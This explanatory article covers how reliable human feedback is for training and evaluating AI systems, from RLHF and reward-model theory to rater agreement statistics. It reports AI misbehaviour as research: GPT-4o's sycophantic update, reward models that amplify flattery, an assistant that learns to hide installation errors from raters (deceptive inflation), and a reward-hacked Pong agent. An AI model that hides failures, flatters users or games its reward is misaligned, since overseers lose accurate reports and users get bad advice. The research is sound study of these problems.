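# How reliable human feedback is for training AI systems and for measuring how people perceive them

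## What human feedback is and how it is collected and used

Human feedback is any judgement by a person about an AI system's output, recorded to train or evaluate the system. Chatbot developers train language models (the systems that generate a chatbot's text) on records of which answers people preferred. They also use much the same records as evidence of how well people like the product.

Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's Gemini models, may show a user two answers to a question side by side and ask them to choose one. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company then keeps the conversation, both answers, the choice, any comment, and technical details such as which model wrote an answer. ChatGPT sometimes shows users a similar screen.

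Developers can use the click for training or evaluation. In a training set, it becomes a record of the prompt (the user's request), the preferred answer and the dispreferred answer. Google's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes this format for customers who want to tune a model themselves. In an evaluation, the click is counted with other votes to calculate a percentage. Suppose the left answer came from a new model and the right one from the current model. If the new model wins 5,500 of 10,000 such votes, the developer can report a 55% win rate to whoever decides on the launch.

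Neither record includes the reason for the choice. In a forum post titled *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complained of having to choose between two answers that were practically identical, or sometimes both wrong. Whichever answer a user clicks is still recorded as a preference.

Developers can also use the same kind of feedback both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their clicks and usage looked good. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and validating users at the expense of good advice. A test that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training will probably miss faults in that feedback.

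### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to improve a model using preference records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output is given a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, which has learned to predict human judgements.

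*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known version of the method. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. RLHF itself then took three steps.

**Collecting comparisons.** For each prompt, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking saves labour because each ranking gives many pairs to compare, from six pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.

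**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Nobody ever gives it a correct score to copy. It has only the choices, so it needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Repeating this over all the pairs pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers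 down.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score means that people would probably prefer this answer to the others on offer, which may all be bad. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) draw this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They also allow for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The InstructGPT formula has no such allowance.

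**Optimising the language model.** In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labels anything at this stage. The reward model replaces the contractors, so any pattern it learned from their choices, intended or not, shapes the language model's answers.

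This creates a well-known hazard called overoptimisation, in which training pushes a model so hard towards an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the model trained by imitation alone, which discourages the model from moving far from that starting point. Christiano and colleagues had already met the problem in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely. They addressed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the system's behaviour changed.

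### Ways of collecting feedback

Pairwise choice is only one of the methods in use.

| Method | Who answers | When | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Annotators; sometimes users who receive two answers | Right after reading both | The prompt, both answers and the choice, sometimes with its strength |
| Ranking | Annotators | Right after reading several answers | An order from best to worst |
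| Numerical rating | Annotators; sometimes users | Right after reading one answer | A score, for example from 1 to 7 |
| Written critique | Annotators, or users with a comment box | After reading one answer | Free text on what is wrong or what to change |
| Thumbs clicks | Users who feel moved to click | Usually during the conversation | Up or down, often with the whole conversation |
| Live A/B test | A sample of users who receive a new version | During ordinary use | Averages for each version: clicks, choices, amount of use |
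| Public voting site | Visitors who come to compare models | Right after reading two models' answers | A vote for one model, or a tie |
| Questionnaire | Users or participants in a study | After a session, or weeks later | Answers to fixed questions, for example about trust |
| Behavioural traces | Nobody answers; software logs what users do | Over days or months | Return visits, length of use, abandoned conversations |

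The categories in the table overlap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". It produces a number, like a rating, but the number records a comparison. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. The team reduced the eight points to A or B before training the reward model, so a hesitant choice counted as much as an emphatic one. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

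Written critique carries the most information per answer and is the most awkward to use, since a sentence is not a reward. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) offers one route. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) has a model rewrite its first answer in the light of the critique several times over, picks the rewrite that best takes the critique in, and trains the model on the winners. It depended on size. On a test task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest, at 6.7 billion, 8.7%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

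Who gives feedback matters at least as much as how they give it. Annotators are people recruited or paid to judge outputs, which are usually responses to someone else's request. User feedback comes from people who use a system for their own purposes. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. But they had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could differ from what the customer actually intended.

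Users know what they wanted, but they give feedback only when they feel like it, follow no instructions, and may enjoy hearing that they are right. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers at all, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two roles is difficult in practice because a conversation of several turns needs its author present to continue it.

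Most rows of the table describe judgements that people make within seconds or minutes. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per comparison, which is enough for clips of a simulated robot lasting one or two seconds. But someone who gets advice about a lease or a sore knee learns only weeks later whether it was any good. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what would happen to the output afterwards. They asked instead about things visible in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. Later questionnaires and logs of return visits are collected after some of the consequences, but a person can return to a chatbot out of habit or because their employer pays for it.

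Outsiders can check little of this for commercial models. Lambert writes that a data contract of about $500,000 counts as small, that the data arrives weekly over perhaps six weeks, and that the buyer throws away much of the early data. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Much of the research on reliability therefore has to rely on public datasets and new experiments.

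### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong. A scale that reads 68, 73 and 69 for a person who weighs 70 kilograms is unreliable, even though the average is right.

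Averaging many readings reduces a scale's random error but not its consistent error. Similarly, an annotator who picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday adds noise, which tends to average out in a larger dataset. But if annotators share a bias, such as preferring confident answers whether or not they are true, more data only reinforces that bias in the reward model.

A constant error cancels in a comparison. If an annotator gives every answer two points too many, the differences between the scores are unaffected. That is one reason to ask people to compare answers instead of scoring them. Christiano and colleagues gave a related argument, that people found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores. But an error that depends on the answer, such as two extra points for only some answers, doesn't always cancel and can change which answer is preferred.

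Validity also depends on how the rater interprets the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" could be entirely consistent and still measure something other than what the developer intended. The InstructGPT project deliberately changed what its contractors prioritised, from helpfulness when labelling training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Wording and layout can also shift answers unintentionally.

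Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the RLHF pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They consider this a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers, and they think many tasks with a clear gap in quality meet these conditions. They doubt that the assumptions hold for judgements about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or appropriate.

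### Why developers adopted it

Reinforcement learning had done best where a program could compute the reward, as in a game with a score. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how to write such a program for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, though anyone can recognise when the job is done well. Having a person score every attempt was impractical because the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. RLHF instead trained a reward model on human feedback, so people had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions.

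The method worked well on several simulated robot tasks where the researchers could check it against a known reward. They hid that reward from the system and trained it on 700 human comparisons instead, and it did nearly as well as a system that saw the reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Human labels there often did about as well as 40% fewer labels from an error-free simulated judge, so 5,500 human comparisons were about as useful as roughly 3,300 perfect ones. Human error and inconsistency made the labels less useful, but a larger labeling budget could make up for that. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

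InstructGPT extended the method to general requests in ordinary language. Contractors preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

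The main measure of success this time was more human feedback, from people hired through the same firms, with no hidden true score to check against. Some other results are closer to matters of fact. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in two standard tests of social bias.

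### Its place in training in 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside human feedback. For mathematics and code, they use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. For open-ended tasks, many use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque and need people's judgements, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

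AI-generated judgements can also replace the human ones in the older method. A model reads two answers and picks one, sometimes by reference to written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI judge does. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that rubric scores can also become preference labels. Most of these substitutes still involve people, who have to write the principles and decide whether the AI judge is any good.

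Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that the vast majority of alignment training for its Claude 4 models was standard RLHF data from chats. The company found that this training carried over poorly to models that act through software tools. It has since added worked examples of ethical reasoning and documents about Claude's constitution, a written statement of the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic (2026) still lists data from user feedback and bug reports among the training material for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

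Other developers describe similar practices. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that Google uses human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family and trains models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its rewards combined several criteria, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that after such a click the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it to train models, study user behaviour and assess the service.

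None of these documents states how much weight human judgements have relative to the other signals. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

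## What theory says people's choices can reveal

RLHF uses people's choices to infer scores that should reflect what they value. Theorists have studied when that inference can succeed, usually by assuming the developer has unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm. Any failure that remains under those conditions comes from the choices themselves, so collecting more of them won't fix it.

### Random error and bias

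Suppose a user's question contains a factual mistake. One answer corrects the mistake and has a value of 1 to the user. The other is false but flattering and has a value of 0. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula prefer the true answer 73% of the time.

If carelessness reverses 30% of their labels at random, the true answer wins 59% of comparisons (70% of 73%, plus 30% of 27%). A reward model fitted to these labels estimates the gap between the answers as 0.37 instead of 1, but still ranks them correctly. The developer needs about eight times as many comparisons to be as sure of the winner as without the noise.

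Unlike random label flips, bias can make the wrong answer more likely to win a majority as the sample grows. Suppose that no labels flip, but annotators add 1.5 to the score of any answer that flatters. They now score the false answer at 1.5 and the true one at 1, so the false answer wins 62% of comparisons. It has about a 99% chance of winning a majority of 100 comparisons and is practically certain to win a majority of 1,000.

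The idea that noisy labels can still reveal people's preferences has good theoretical support. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has a fixed chance of being reversed and that the developer knows this chance, and builds a training method around it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers any chance of reversal below 50%, the point at which labels become random, provided the training penalty has a certain symmetry. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a reward model that agrees with noisy annotations will, with high probability, also agree with the true ordering.

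Experiments fit the theory fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset after replacing some of its labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, accuracy on a standard test was 80%, close to the result with clean labels. It was 72% with three quarters corrupted, and fell to 53%, about chance, only when every label was random. Accuracy fell more on the harder chat comparisons, from 68% at the lowest level of corruption to 55% at three quarters.

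All of this assumes that errors have nothing to do with what the answers contain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual treatment of disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, and considers whether a rater's state when labelling shifts the preference itself. The data doesn't include the reasons for choices, so nobody can tell from it whether a tired annotator answered at random or started to favour short answers.

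*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens to a bias towards agreement when data is unlimited. It considers pairs in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, it takes the log-odds that people prefer the endorsement, which is the score gap the Bradley-Terry formula needs to explain the votes. If the average of these log-odds is positive, the reward model scores endorsement above correction on average. In the example above, the average is 0.5.

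Endorsement can win most of the pairs and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose it wins nine pairs with 55% of the vote each and loses a tenth with 5%. In log-odds, the nine narrow wins add up to 1.8 and the heavy loss subtracts 2.9, so the reward model favours correction. The correspondence between the average and the reward model's preference is exact only if people's choices follow the formula the model uses. If they don't, the conclusion is safe only when the bias is larger than the formula's average error.

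Training then magnifies the gap the reward model has learned. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β is the strength of the optimisation. If a model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time before training and β is 4, the biased annotators' gap of 0.5 raises that share to 65%, while the careless annotators' labels cut it to about 5%. If the model never gives the flattering answer before training, the share stays at zero.

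### Separating what people want from how they decide

The votes in the example don't establish that the extra 1.5 for flattery was a mistake; that was an assumption. The log-odds of 0.5 in favour of the flattering answer are the sum of how much more people value that answer and how far their judgement errs towards it, and both are unknown. A value gap of −1 with an error of 1.5 fits the votes perfectly, but so does a value gap of 0.5 with no error. In the second case, people like flattery and the reward model is right.

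Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They prove this in one line by pairing the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

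The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Several absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts from a fixed rule.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
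- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any program that explains the behaviour must be able to generate it, and these three are barely more complex than the simplest program that can. Adding one minus sign in front of a realistic explanation's reward function and another inside its planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

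The argument still has to show that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but state this as a conjecture. A realistic explanation must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. These conditions seem mild, and the first theorem doesn't need them.

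A chatbot user who always picks the answer that agrees with her may value agreement and be choosing well. Or she may value truth but treat agreement with her existing beliefs as a sign of accuracy. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more of them would not show which is right. Yet a good assistant would agree with her in the first case and correct her in the second.

To tell them apart, a developer needs a model of how the user gets from what she values to what she clicks, and the evidence for that model can't come from the clicks themselves. The developer could start by asking her, but that assumes that what she says about herself is more reliable than her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. The developer could also pay her for spotting false answers and measure how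 often answers that agree with her mislead her, but that assumes she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and think a few modest ones might be enough. People constantly infer one another's wishes from behaviour, and often agree about them, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

RLHF makes its own strong assumption, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that if people choose exactly this way and see everything relevant, their choice probabilities determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. That is enough for a developer to find the best behaviour.

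### How accurate the model of the user must be

No model of human reasoning will be perfect, so it matters how much its errors affect the result. In the flattery example, an error in the estimated bias changes the result by the same amount. A developer who estimates the bias at 1.2 instead of 1.5 infers that the true answer is better by 0.7 instead of 1, and any estimate above 0.5 still gives the correct ranking.

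Wrongly assuming that people are rational can distort inferences about their goals more than their irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who were irrational in different ways and tried to infer their goals from their behaviour. Assuming that everyone was roughly rational harmed the inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes normal foresight wrongly concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good, whereas one who knows about the short-sightedness does not.

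Two groups have tried to prove how accurate the model must be, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first study tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions in such a task, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true goals are very far from the inferred ones. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

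Their main result is more hopeful, but it requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of something never makes a person less inclined to choose it. (Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.) The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the error in the human model, so halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward error. This pattern held in simulations of biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling events. It also held in a test with ten people playing a moon-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model of the players improved, the inferred goal got closer to the real one. But Hong and colleagues improved their model by mixing in a copy of the players' recorded behaviour, which a psychologist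 building a model from theory wouldn't have.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject this optimism. They object that, under Hong and colleagues' measure of distance, two reward functions can be close even when they rank every course of action in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function best fits the data, and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Using a stricter measure, they find that small errors in observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a person who very slightly prefers tea and a person who very slightly prefers coffee both choose almost at random, so their behaviour is nearly identical even though their preferences are opposite.

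In this analysis, even a slightly wrong guess about how heavily people discount the future can yield a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Misjudging how noisy their choices are is harmless, however, because it stretches or shrinks the scores without reordering them.

These are worst cases, and mistaking a tiny preference for its opposite often does little harm. Still, Skalse and Abate have the stronger argument about guarantees. A more accurate model of human psychology is certain to give better inferences only under a condition that nobody in this exchange has checked for ratings of text. Both papers also study people performing tasks rather than judging outputs. A choice between two finished answers involves no discount rate, so the result about discounting probably matters more for systems that act over many steps.

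### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that raters know what they are judging. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads a log of the commands' output. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If it does and an installation fails, the log shows nothing about it, so the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

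Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 and a skipped one 0. A rater who sees a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −0.2, and values a log with a visible error at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the silent log 69% of the time, even though the same failure may have produced both. The rater has reasoned sensibly, but the reward model learns to favor hiding errors.

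Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, when raters see only part of what a system does, RLHF rewards behaviour for how good it looks to them. If the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, the resulting system must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the system's results more than they would if it behaved in the best way, and they approve of it more. In overjustification, the system gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

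Overjustification, which is less familiar, appears in a second example. A successful installation normally writes nothing to the log, so a sceptical rater suspects that nothing happened. The assistant learns to print long progress reports that prove the work was done, even though the rater dislikes reading them. Lang and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

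The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that data is unlimited, and that a single rater with fixed values chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, based on what they believe happened. It also assumes that the rater doesn't know in advance how the system behaves. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would discount the silent log by the right amount, which would eliminate the problem. Ordinary users know much less and reason much less accurately than that. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a summary of web pages they never opened is judging from a partial view.

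Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what raters believed. In the progress-report example, Lang and colleagues show that the feedback then contains enough information to recover the true values. In the hidden-error example it doesn't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so raters' choices can't distinguish the two. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed every time. It found the best behaviour in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that the feedback would remain ambiguous. When the feedback is unambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, a more reassuring result than Skalse and Abate's for behaviour.

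Writing down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is infeasible except in toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes recording only how strongly the rater believes that certain relevant features are present. Its motivating example comes from early RLHF work, where an evaluator approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball. A developer who knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat the approval as support for grasping. The proposal is so far theoretical.

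### When raters want different things

Training data usually pools choices from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

A vote shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 raters each gain 1 more from answer X than from answer Y, and 40 raters each gain 5 more from Y than from X. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, X wins with 60% of the vote, even though the total gain is 60 from X and 200 from Y.

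Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but deprives low-income students of information about how to afford college.

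A reward model fitted to pooled choices provably ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the other answers, on average. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit, even if most people prefer the answer with the higher average benefit in every pair. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants X to win may do best by voting against X's closest rival, even when they like the rival.

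The two rankings agree when each person's benefit from an answer differs from the average by an amount that is independent from answer to answer and follows the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. Information about the Pell Grant violates it, because it divides users far more sharply than other content does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on how people differ, no method can always use comparisons to recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

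This result and the 60–40 example both assume that people always choose the answer they prefer. Some randomness in their choices helps. If the same 100 raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60 who mildly prefer X pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer Y pick it 99% of the time. Y then wins with about 56% of the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make the general point that noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people are more consistent when they care more.

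Choices show how strong a preference is only up to a point, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. If 80 raters gain 1 from X and 20 gain 50 from Y, X wins with 58% of the vote, although the total gains are 80 from X and 1,000 from Y. Gölz and colleagues calculated the worst case. They put everyone's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one about 99% of the time. With one comparison per person, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the highest achievable average benefit. Standard RLHF can do worse, especially since developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point. These figures are for the least favourable population possible, and a real one may lose very little.

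Asking people to rank more than two answers at a time would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. The rankings used to train InstructGPT met that minimum, but its reward model learned from them only as sets of pairs.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators are given. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 25%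 for the model trained on both. Each annotator may have followed their instructions, but the combined model had no information about which instructions applied. Training on harmlessness alone doesn't solve the problem, because that model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

### What raters believe the system can do

A rater's choice may also depend on what they expect the AI system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safe one. A rater who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car wobbles, that preference will have taught it to take a road where it can drive off the edge.

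Their theory replaces the value of what the rater saw with the value of each action given how the rater expects the system to behave afterwards. The ideal belief is the one whose resulting choices produce the best trained system, and it may be far from perfect. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by δ compared with the ideal, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, the bound allows a loss of up to 100δ, so it is weak for long tasks. The proof also assumes noiseless choices between single actions and a simple system that follows every choice.

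Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200, two cliff squares worth −200 and a penalty of 1 per step. They made the agent move at random some of the time and generated preferences from simulated raters who assumed different amounts of randomness. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The difference was large for an agent with no randomness, which had an average return of 7.9 with accurate beliefs and 1.7 to 3.5 with pessimistic ones. At the 10% level, though, raters who wrongly assumed a perfect agent did better than accurate ones (3.1 against 1.5). At 30%, accurate beliefs did better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

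They also ran a study in which people recruited online compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis covered 138, or 46 in each group. It used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

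People who had seen the crash had a slightly stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. This is evidence that a short video can shift preferences over identical clips, which counts against any theory in which a choice depends only on the clips. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about the car's ability caused the shift, because a crash video might just remind people that crashes are bad. Participants' written comments do suggest that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car's driving.

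### From thresholds to sizes

Much of this theory yields thresholds. In the opening example, the false answer wins only if the flattery bonus exceeds 1. At 0.5, the true answer still gets 62% of the vote. No theorem gives the size of the bonus for actual annotators, the share of users who suspect a silent log, or the share who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant.

Shapira and colleagues tried to measure how often agreement crosses the threshold. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring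 one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but exceptions were common. The figure is only indirect evidence about the annotators. A reward model might favour agreement because its annotators did, or because it generalised badly from their choices about something else. Shapira and colleagues also note that their theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. Real training has neither, so the drift towards agreement could be larger or smaller than the theory predicts.

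## Studies of agreement and consistency among raters

Researchers usually estimate how large raters' errors are by showing several people the same answers and counting how often they agree. A less common but often more informative test is to show the same person the same answers twice.

### What an agreement figure means

Anthropic collected the choices in HH-RLHF, its public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, from workers hired online. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers labelled about 320 of the same comparisons and agreed with the workers on about 63% of them. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, so the figure needs a correction for chance. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

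$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If each rater picks the first answer half the time, p_e is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26.

The correction matters most when one label is very common. If two people each mark 95% of answers "safe" at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0. For this reason, Kraus and Kroll advise against reporting raw agreement percentages in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025). They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when each person rates only some of the items. Some versions of these statistics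 also count small differences on a rating scale as less disagreement than large ones.

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires strong assumptions. If every comparison has a right answer, and researchers and workers each find it with probability p and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 63% then means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, so p is about 75%. If the researchers were instead right 90% of the time, the workers were right about 66% of the time. If the two groups shared some errors, both estimates are too high.

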